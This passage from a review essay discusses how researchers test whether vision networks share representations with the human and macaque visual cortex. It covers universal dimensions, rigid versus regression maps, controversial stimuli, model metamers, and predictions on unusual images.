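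The test detects surplus features that ordinary regression misses, much as predicting the network from the brain does. It assesses a whole layer, so a layer with a complete set of V1-like units could fail because it also contains units for faces. That failure would be evidence against the layer being organised like V1, but not against it containing V1's information.

Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish between using a network as a tool for predicting brain responses and treating it as a computational model of the visual cortex. A high regression score may be enough for a tool. They would also want a computational model to reproduce the relations between regions and to hold up in experiments that test causes instead of correlations. By this standard, the 13 regions in which a network matched or beat another brain at predicting responses show only that networks have become good predictive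 tools.

They also suggest why moderate scores are so common. Natural images have strong statistical regularities, and any system that learns from them may arrive at some of the same general-purpose features, whatever it goes on to compute. If so, networks and brains do share some features, and comparisons between networks should also find them.

### Dimensions that recur across networks

The universal dimensions that Chen and Bonner identified are features of this kind. In four sets of networks, they reduced each layer to its principal components and gave every component two scores. Its universality score is a median correlation, measuring how well the other networks in the set predict it by ridge regression. Its brain similarity score is a mean correlation, measuring how well eight people's fMRI responses predict it, so the regression runs from brain to network. Both scores came from 872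 photographs.

| What varies in the set | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation of the two scores | Allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, meaning they were peculiar to one network and not predictable from the brain. A small group scored highly on both. Hardly any dimensions were predictable from the brain but absent from other networks. Such dimensions are where one would expect the benefit of a particular brain-like architecture or task to appear.

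Strong components are easier to predict from anything, so the last column holds a component's rank constant. This reduces the correlations by about 40% to 55%, but they remain well above zero.

The correlation is highest in the untrained networks, so it does not by itself show that learning matters. Natural images passed through random filters also produce dimensions that recur from network to network, but brain responses predict these much less accurately than they predict the dimensions that recur across trained networks. This difference in accuracy is the evidence that training leads networks towards features that people also have.

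Chen and Bonner also obtained much the same scores when they matched each dimension to a single counterpart instead of a weighted sum. But they discarded all information about where in the image a feature occurs, so their results concern which features the systems share, not how the systems arrange them in space.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, 2026) examined what the recurring dimensions represent. They computed the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects in each of 162 networks and decomposed each network's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then measured how often each of the 8,100 dimensions reappeared in other networks, and asked people online to judge the images that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions.

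People found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects by meaning, such as animals, food or household objects, whether or not the objects also looked alike. Architecture, training objective, training data, size and accuracy each failed to explain which networks had a larger number of universal dimensions. Networks with more of them better predicted both macaque IT and human similarity judgements. This fits the macaque studies in which the units that IT predicted well also predicted behaviour better.

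### Rigid and flexible maps to the same brains

A network and the brain can share a set of dimensions but give them different relative strengths. A rigid map can test whether the strengths match, because it can rotate or reflect a representation but not stretch it.

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied rigid maps to the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each of the eight participants, they trained a separate encoder that compresses fMRI responses into an embedding, a smaller set of features that changes as little as possible when the person sees the same image again. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one person's embedding with another's, using only the overall shape of the two sets of points. The two people had seen different images, so the method had no matched pairs to learn from.

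The test used 515 held-out images that all eight people had seen. For each image, it involved rotating one person's response and finding the nearest response from another person. Once the rotations were made consistent across all eight people, the nearest response was to the same image 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance.

They also mapped four networks, three for images and one for text, to the embeddings, this time fitting the maps on matched images. The near-rigid map does no stretching, but it has to allow for a different number of features on each side. The table compares the best network with maps between people that were also fitted on matched images.

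| Map | From another person | From the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid or near-rigid | 88% | 29% |
| Ridge regression | 89% | 51% |

Letting a map stretch features, rather than only rotate them, adds almost nothing between people but makes a large difference for networks. Even with stretching, networks fall well short of the 82% that rotations between people achieved without any matched images. They fall short even though their maps could learn from the thousands of images used to train the encoders, while the maps between people had at most 485 shared images.

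The choice of map also changed which network did best. A vision transformer trained on labels led with the near-rigid map, at 29% to DINOv2's 24%. Ridge regression raised the label-trained transformer to 41% and DINOv2 to 51%. Ridge regression alone would make DINOv2 seem the most human-like of the four networks, although its features in their original proportions fit the human embeddings less well than the label-trained transformer's.

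This is some of the most direct evidence that networks have human-like features, but in different proportions than humans do. It also suggests that maps for comparing visual cortex should perhaps be about as flexible as a rotation, much stricter than the linear maps that Thobani and colleagues found to work best on raw fMRI responses.

The encoders make both conclusions less secure. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of a common encoder design and training objective from the geometry of the responses. One step of the encoder is a form of canonical correlation analysis, which usually gives all components the same variance. This could remove differences between people in the strength of each component before the comparison, and the networks' features did not go through this step. Running those features, with added noise, through the same kind of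 encoder would be a fairer test. The study also used only the final layer of each network, and another layer might match better.

### Changes from one image to another

A fitted map can translate single images well and still fail to show which differences between images the two systems have in common. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, tests this by following a change, such as the one from an inanimate object to an animal, through both systems. The change comes from a third representation of the images, for example one based on their captions. One linear map turns it into a change in brain activity and another turns it into a change in network activations. A third map translates from brain to network. If Δ is the change, the test is whether

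translate(brain(Δ)) = network(Δ).

The score is the average of two ratios, one for each direction of comparison. Each ratio is the average mismatch between the two sides divided by the mismatch after shuffling the changes. A score of zero means perfect agreement.

A simulated brain represented five factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One network kept only the two position factors, and another kept only the other three. Canonical correlation analysis gave both networks a score of 0.99. Kamitani's score was 0.02 for the factors a network kept and about 0.57 for those it had lost, so it showed which factors each network lacked.

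The real data came from five people who had viewed photographs of objects. The analysis used three networks, and three representations to define the changes. Kamitani tested each property by reading it out of these representations. Only DreamSim, which was designed to capture human judgements of visual similarity, passed this check for all six main properties, so the table gives its scores separately.

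| Property | All three representations | DreamSim only | Region with the best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | 0.61 | 0.45 | V1 |
| Spatial frequency | 0.59 | 0.45 | V1 |
| Texture energy | 0.52 | 0.40 | V1 |
| Curvilinearity | 0.69 | 0.58 | V2 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 | Higher visual cortex |
| Animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 | Higher visual cortex |

Agreement on the simplest properties was highest between early visual areas and early or middle layers, while agreement on animacy and real-world size was highest between higher visual cortex and late layers. A permutation test supported this pattern, which also appeared in the four people whose data Kamitani had set aside to confirm it.

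Animacy is the best preserved of the six, with an average of 0.39. With DreamSim alone, it is barely ahead of texture energy. Most of its lead in the average comes from the other two representations, which did not pass the check for several of the visual properties.

Shuffling is also a lenient standard. In the simulation, a network that contained none of the five factors scored between 0.57 and 0.59 instead of 1.0. That baseline may not apply exactly to fMRI, but it means scores such as 0.58 for curvilinearity or 0.59 for size are not good evidence of a shared change. The best score for animacy, 0.19 in higher visual cortex, is much stronger evidence.

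### How much of the representation is shared

The dimensions most likely to be shared with human vision are those that recur across networks, which brain responses also predict unusually well. Many of them group objects by kind. The clearest case is the distinction between animals and other things, which Kamitani's test also identifies.

Universal dimensions make up only part of what a network represents. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions to see how much each contributes to a network's own table of similarities. A dimension's contribution was unrelated to its universality, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions, so the dimensions peculiar to a network shape its geometry as much as the common ones do. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that a handful of universal dimensions preserves most of a network's similarity to the brain, because the rest of the network's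 geometry contributes little to that similarity.

These dimensions may also be only a small part of what people share. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that different people's responses to natural scenes have dimensions in common across nearly four orders of magnitude, from the strongest to the extremely weak. Nakamura and colleagues found that three dimensions held 89% of the weight in their reference, but their method is biased towards finding few, because each reference used only 103 images and the regression chose the fewest dimensions, up to 20, that predicted about as well as the best option. A network that matches people on ten dimensions could therefore pass most current tests and still miss nearly all of the finer structure that people's visual cortices share.

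The strong, recurring dimensions can therefore be called shared in the sense that networks and people both make these distinctions. Networks and people seem to give them different weights, though, at least relative to the embeddings in the study of rigid maps, so the claim does not cover weighting.

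## Testing models on images built to make them disagree

The clearest distinction that networks and people share is between animals and other things. In ordinary photographs, though, animals also tend to have fur, rounded outlines and grass behind them, and a network could separate them from furniture by any of these. A linear map fitted to such photographs would predict human responses well whichever the network used. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that, because of this ambiguity, a good prediction across varied images does not show which property of the images is responsible for it. They argue that researchers need controlled experiments to find out, changing one property and holding the others fixed.

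### Good predictions from the wrong features

Bowers and colleagues describe simulations in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the object's category, and trained a network to classify the altered photographs. The network learned to rely on this misleading cue. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from macaque IT.

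With representational similarity analysis, the result depended on where the patches were. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in IT, the network matched IT as well as one trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs. With linear regression, the network predicted IT much better whenever the test images contained patches, regardless of their arrangement.

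We would expect this from a linear map. The patch marks the category, and IT responds differently to different categories, so features that encode the patch can predict the part of the response that depends on category. The map can rearrange the categories freely, so their original layout hardly matters. This case is extreme because the researchers added an explicit cue to the category, but texture in natural photographs can also reveal the category of an object that people recognise by its shape.

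Controlled experiments separate such cues. In one test, a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but one network labelled it an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its three most probable answers. Other experiments altered silhouettes in two ways. Researchers either jittered the contour, which spoils the local shape but keeps the overall form, or put the parts in the wrong places. Networks had more trouble with the jittered silhouettes, while people had more trouble with the rearranged ones.

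The preference for texture is largely a feature of older networks. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters followed shape in 87% of images where shape and texture conflicted, compared with about 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most earlier networks. But a network can choose the same answer as people while using different evidence. Linsley and Serre report in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) that networks' strategies are moving further from human ones as the networks become larger and more accurate.

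Unfamiliar objects more directly challenge the fits to similarity judgements, which used photographs of familiar things. In one study of novel objects built from blocks, the best network matched people's similarity judgements 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that infers three-dimensional shape matched them 87% of the time. A fitted map might close part of this gap, but only if the features encode how an object's parts are arranged. Bowers and colleagues cite experiments in which networks remained insensitive to the arrangement of parts even after training on it.

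### What the replies establish

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) respond on behalf of Brain-Score, the public benchmark, by proposing to turn the experiments that Bowers and colleagues list into benchmarks, so that anyone can see which networks fail and try to improve them. They had already done this for one experiment on the arrangement of object parts. The four networks in the original study had failed, but some networks in the benchmark version matched the human data to within the noise ceiling. A failure can therefore result more from a study's choice of networks than from a limitation of networks in general.

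DiCarlo and colleagues also point out that two of the cited studies had no human data to compare the networks with. Three others measured things such as reaction times, which most networks have no standard way of predicting.

In another reply, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that no list of failures could refute neural networks as a class, because networks can approximate any dynamical system and so can express any mechanism the brain might use. Each particular network is a hypothesis, and its failures help researchers develop a better one. The discovery of the texture preference, for example, led to training methods that reduce it. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise value networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study many phenomena together.

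The argument protects the research programme, but it also limits what we can conclude from a high score. If the class can express any mechanism, finding that some network predicts visual cortex is no evidence for a particular mechanism. That evidence can only come from comparing specific networks, which flexible fitting makes harder.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues respond that they never proposed abandoning networks. They welcome the new benchmarks if the score measures how well a network reproduces the effect of each manipulation. An average over all images can hide a network's failure to do this. If people recognise 90% of intact outlines and 50% of scrambled ones, a network that recognises 70% of both has the same average but shows no effect of scrambling.

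They also question Sexton and Love's test, which replaced a network layer's activations with brain data. Object recognition accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one dataset and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. Even a successful result would not show that the brain and the network share representations, because a linear map could translate shape information in the cortex into texture features in the network.

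None of the replies explains how an average prediction score on ordinary images could rule out that a model relies on the wrong features, so the objection stands on this central point. But DiCarlo and colleagues show that benchmarks can include controlled experiments, so the two sides disagree more about how to describe the results so far than about what to do next.

### Choosing a map to suit the research goal

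The dispute is partly about what the prediction is for. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) argue that the research goal should determine the map. Researchers may want accurate predictions, an interpretable result or a biologically plausible one, and each of these aims covers several more specific goals that restrict the map in different ways. None of these goals simply requires a linear map. Ivanova and colleagues recommend estimating a map's complexity instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear.

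A linear map can have a million entries to fit if it is a full matrix, and the nonlinear three-step transform that Thobani and colleagues used is hardly more complex than the linear map it contains.

If the goal is only prediction, any map that works on the relevant images will do. An engineer can make the map as flexible as the data support, but should test it under the conditions in which it will be used. For example, a map that has to work on line drawings should be tested on line drawings, not only on photographs.

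Decoding means reading information out of brain activity, and the right map, or decoder, depends on the goal. To control a device, researchers can use whatever decoder is most accurate. If they claim that another brain area could use the information, the decoder should be no more powerful than the connections to that area, because a very complex decoder could extract an object's category even from the retina.

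When researchers use a linear map to explain human vision, the map is part of their hypothesis, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte argued about the ridge penalty. Researchers therefore need a reason for the map's complexity that doesn't depend on the score. They should also fix the map's weights before the decisive test, because refitting them to the test data could make a wrong hypothesis fit.

### How to synthesise a controversial image

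Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used the networks to choose the images, whereas a controlled experiment usually starts with a researcher's idea about which cue matters. A controversial stimulus is an image for which two models give incompatible answers. A person's answer cannot match both, so it is evidence against at least one of the models.

For models A and B and categories a and b, the controversy score of an image x is

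c(x) = min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)},

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A assigns to category a being in the image. Suppose A gives a 7 a probability of 0.90 and a 3 a probability of 0.10, while B gives 0.15 and 0.80. The four values are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. Because the score takes the minimum, it is high only if both models are confident and they contradict each other.

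The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. The search can fail, and it must fail if the two models assign the same images to the two categories.

A controversial image needs no correct label in advance, because people decide afterwards what it shows. By contrast, researchers who make adversarial images usually assume that a small enough change leaves the true category the same.

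### Which networks people agreed with

Golan and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Most of the networks were trained only to assign labels. Others were generative, meaning they also learned what images of each category look like. People rated how likely each category was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and could give every category a zero. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

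| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and other models | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 in each of two batches |
| Ordinary images | 100 | 60 |
| Participants | 30 | 60 |
| Best overall | Analysis by Synthesis (generative) | JEM-20 (classifier and generative) |
| Best on ordinary images | Classifiers | VGG-16 (classifier) |

The last two rows show the main result. Ordinary images alone favored a classifier in both experiments, but the controversial images reversed the order. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

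When both models were ordinary classifiers, the search usually produced images that looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently assigned them to a different category. One classifier still detected digits in these images even though it had also trained on images without digits. When one model was generative, digit images almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected.

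Golan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the success of Analysis by Synthesis. The model has a separate network for each digit, but giving a classifier the same structure did not help. Features from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet did no better than the generative model. The generative model also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

The comparison on photographs is more tightly controlled because JEM-20 has the same architecture as one of the classifiers. The main difference is that JEM-20 is also trained to assign high likelihood to real images, though it also refines its early representation of each image in 20 extra steps. JEM-20 was clearly ahead over the whole set. On the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from two adversarially trained networks, so generative training is not the only way to bring a model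 closer to people.

The overall ranking also depends on which models are included. Six of the nine digit models were trained as classifiers, and they form 15 of the 36 pairs. About 300 of the 720 images were therefore built to make two classifiers disagree, and people saw no digit in many of them. A model could score considerably better just by assigning low probabilities to such images, which would make it similar to people in a real but narrower way than representing digits as they do.

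All of these networks are small by current standards, but a later result with much larger models also favours generative ones. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos used text-to-image generators as classifiers by testing which label best helped the generator reconstruct an image. When shape and texture conflicted, the labels from one generator, Imagen, matched the shape 99% of the time. The generators' mistakes also resembled human mistakes more closely than those of earlier models did. This supports the idea that learning the structure of images makes a model more human-like, although the generators also learned from vast numbers of captions.

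### Images that a network treats as the same

Controversial images expose differences between models, while metamers test a single model by checking whether people can see differences between images that the model processes as equivalent. The term comes from the study of colour, where two physically different lights can look identical. *MAME* defines metamers more generally as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent.

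To make a model metamer, a researcher records a layer's activations for a photograph, then changes the pixels of a noise image until it produces the same activations in that layer. The later layers receive only these activations, so the network must classify both images the same way. People then try to recognise the synthetic image. If they see only noise, the network discards differences between the two images that matter to people.

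Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks for vision and hearing. These are synthetic images or sounds that produce nearly the same responses in a chosen layer as a natural one. Metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. Adversarial training made them easier to recognise but did not remove the discrepancy. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that some of each network's invariances are specific to that network and not required by the task.

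Feather and colleagues also found that models whose metamers people could recognise did not tend to score higher on the usual brain benchmarks, which mostly use a fitted map and ordinary images. A network can therefore predict brain responses well while responding identically to two images that people would easily tell apart.

Metamers are particularly useful for judging fitted maps because no map can distinguish two images that have the same activations x in a layer. The output xW is the same for both, whatever W is, and the same holds for a nonlinear map. When people respond differently to the two images, every model built on that layer alone must be wrong about at least one of them.

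The test does not work in the other direction, because if a network separates two images that people treat as the same, a fitted map can give zero weight to the features that separate them. Fitting can also create new metamers. With a map of thirty columns on a layer of 1,000 units, there are at least 970 directions in which the activations can change without changing the fitted features xW. To look for these metamers, a researcher would match xW instead of the raw activations. *MAME* describes a newer approach that uses feedback from people to construct metamers.

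However, metamers cannot show whether a network organises images as people do. They show only what information a layer keeps, not how strongly the layer emphasises it. Networks A and B, for example, have exactly the same metamers because one is an invertible transformation of the other.

### Making fitted models disagree

Golan and colleagues did not fit their digit models to people's ratings. They adjusted only a slope and an intercept, shared by all ten digits, to make each model's confidence fit the true labels. Applying the method to the odd-one-out task would take four steps:

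1. Fit W for each network several times on ordinary photographs, each time with a different random half of the images, and then freeze the maps.
2. Search for triplets in which network A picks one image with high probability and network B picks another.
3. Collect people's choices for these triplets and score the frozen models.
4. Repeat the procedure with simulated participants, to check that the right network wins.

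A search for disagreement will also find triplets on which two networks differ only because the data did not determine one of the maps well. The repeated fits in the first step help detect these cases. If every refit of A favours one image and every refit of B favours another, the conflict probably comes from the features. The fourth step is still needed because the penalty could bias all the refits in the same wrong direction.

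Images built to make models disagree could greatly reduce the number of human choices needed to tell the models apart. As an invented example, suppose model A gives the three images in a triplet probabilities of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 of being the odd one out. On an ordinary triplet, a rival might give 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. If A is right and the choices are independent, it takes about 1,300 such choices on average to make A a hundred times as likely as the rival. On a controversial triplet, where the rival gives 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16, it takes about six. With ordinary images, Avitan and Golan's recovery rate stayed below 80% even with 4.2 million choices.

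Some ties would remain, because no image can separate networks such as A and B after fitting. If a search through many images finds no lasting disagreement between two fitted networks, that is evidence that the tie reflects their features rather than a poor choice of photographs.

### Fitted maps on unusual images

Researchers have already taken a simpler step by fitting a map on natural photographs and testing it on other kinds of images. Eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset also viewed 284 synthetic images, including noise, gratings, single words and altered photographs. Alessandro Gifford and colleagues used the responses to these images to test models fitted on the natural scenes. The networks differed more on these images than on the natural scenes, as the comparison of AlexNet with a vision transformer showed. Networks trained without labels also explained the responses to synthetic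 images better than networks trained with labels, a difference that had not appeared with the natural scenes.

In 2024 Spandan Madan and colleagues found large losses in prediction accuracy after much milder changes. They recorded responses in macaque IT to 8,233 natural images, fitted maps on some of the images, and tested the maps on others that differed in a simple property, such as contrast or hue. In the worst case, the models kept only about 20% of the accuracy they had on images like those used for fitting. Predictions were worse when the test images differed more from the fitting images, as measured by the features of an object-recognition network.

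Bowers and colleagues also say that predictions become much worse on new kinds of images, but their evidence is less direct for fitted maps. They cite an fMRI study in which networks resembled the brain less for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. That study used representational similarity analysis, so it tested the networks' original geometry rather than a fitted map.

A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a network has the wrong features. Suppose a voxel responds to animal shape, giving 2 for animals and 0 for furniture. A network has one feature for animal shape and another for fur, and in the training photographs both are 1 for animals and 0 for furniture. Because the two features have identical values in training, ridge regression with a weak penalty gives each a weight close to 1. The model predicts accurately for new photographs in which animal shape and fur still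 occur together. For a sofa with a fur cover, it predicts about 1, but the voxel's response is 0.

A second network that has only the fur feature predicts 2 for the same sofa. Both networks fail, the first because it has the wrong weights on the right feature and the second because it lacks that feature. A researcher can distinguish them by refitting both maps with some unusual images included and testing them on others. The first network would then predict correctly, but the second could not, because a cat and a fur-covered sofa produce the same activation in it.

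The score before refitting shows whether the original map holds beyond ordinary photographs, and the score after refitting shows whether the features contain the information a linear map needs to predict the responses. The noise ceiling also has to be estimated separately for each kind of image, because a grating, for example, may hardly activate a face-selective region, in which case no model can predict much of the measured response.

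### Whether artificial images are a fair test

People also do worse on artificial images. Evolution and experience shaped human vision for natural scenes, and someone who looks at a patch of noise may be unsure what it contains. DiCarlo and colleagues add that hand-made stimuli often cover a tiny fraction of all possible images, so an explanation that works for them may not hold for others.

These tests do not require people to be right, because a model of human vision should also predict people's mistakes, their uncertainty and the cases in which they see nothing. Consistent illusions are among the best evidence about how vision works, because they reveal assumptions that ordinary scenes rarely expose. If people's answers to artificial images were arbitrary, they would disagree with one another and the noise ceiling would fall. But in both of Golan and colleagues' experiments, other people's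 answers predicted a person's answers significantly better than any model did.

The objection is stronger if the question is only about everyday vision. A network could represent ordinary scenes much as people do and still respond differently from people to patterns unfamiliar to both. Failure on synthetic noise would then be evidence against using the network beyond natural images, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it organises natural images as people do.

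People's reports are also indirect. A person who assigns zero to every digit may have seen a faint 3 and been reluctant to say so. Brain recordings avoid this problem, but those from higher visual areas may contain little signal when the images are artificial.

A less contested option is to search large collections for natural photographs on which the fitted models already disagree. Golan and colleagues recommend these photographs as a more powerful kind of ordinary benchmark, but do not think they are enough on their own. A network with many parameters can learn to match human answers across the range of its training images while relying on cues that people don't use, and that range may contain few photographs in which those cues lead to answers people wouldn't give.
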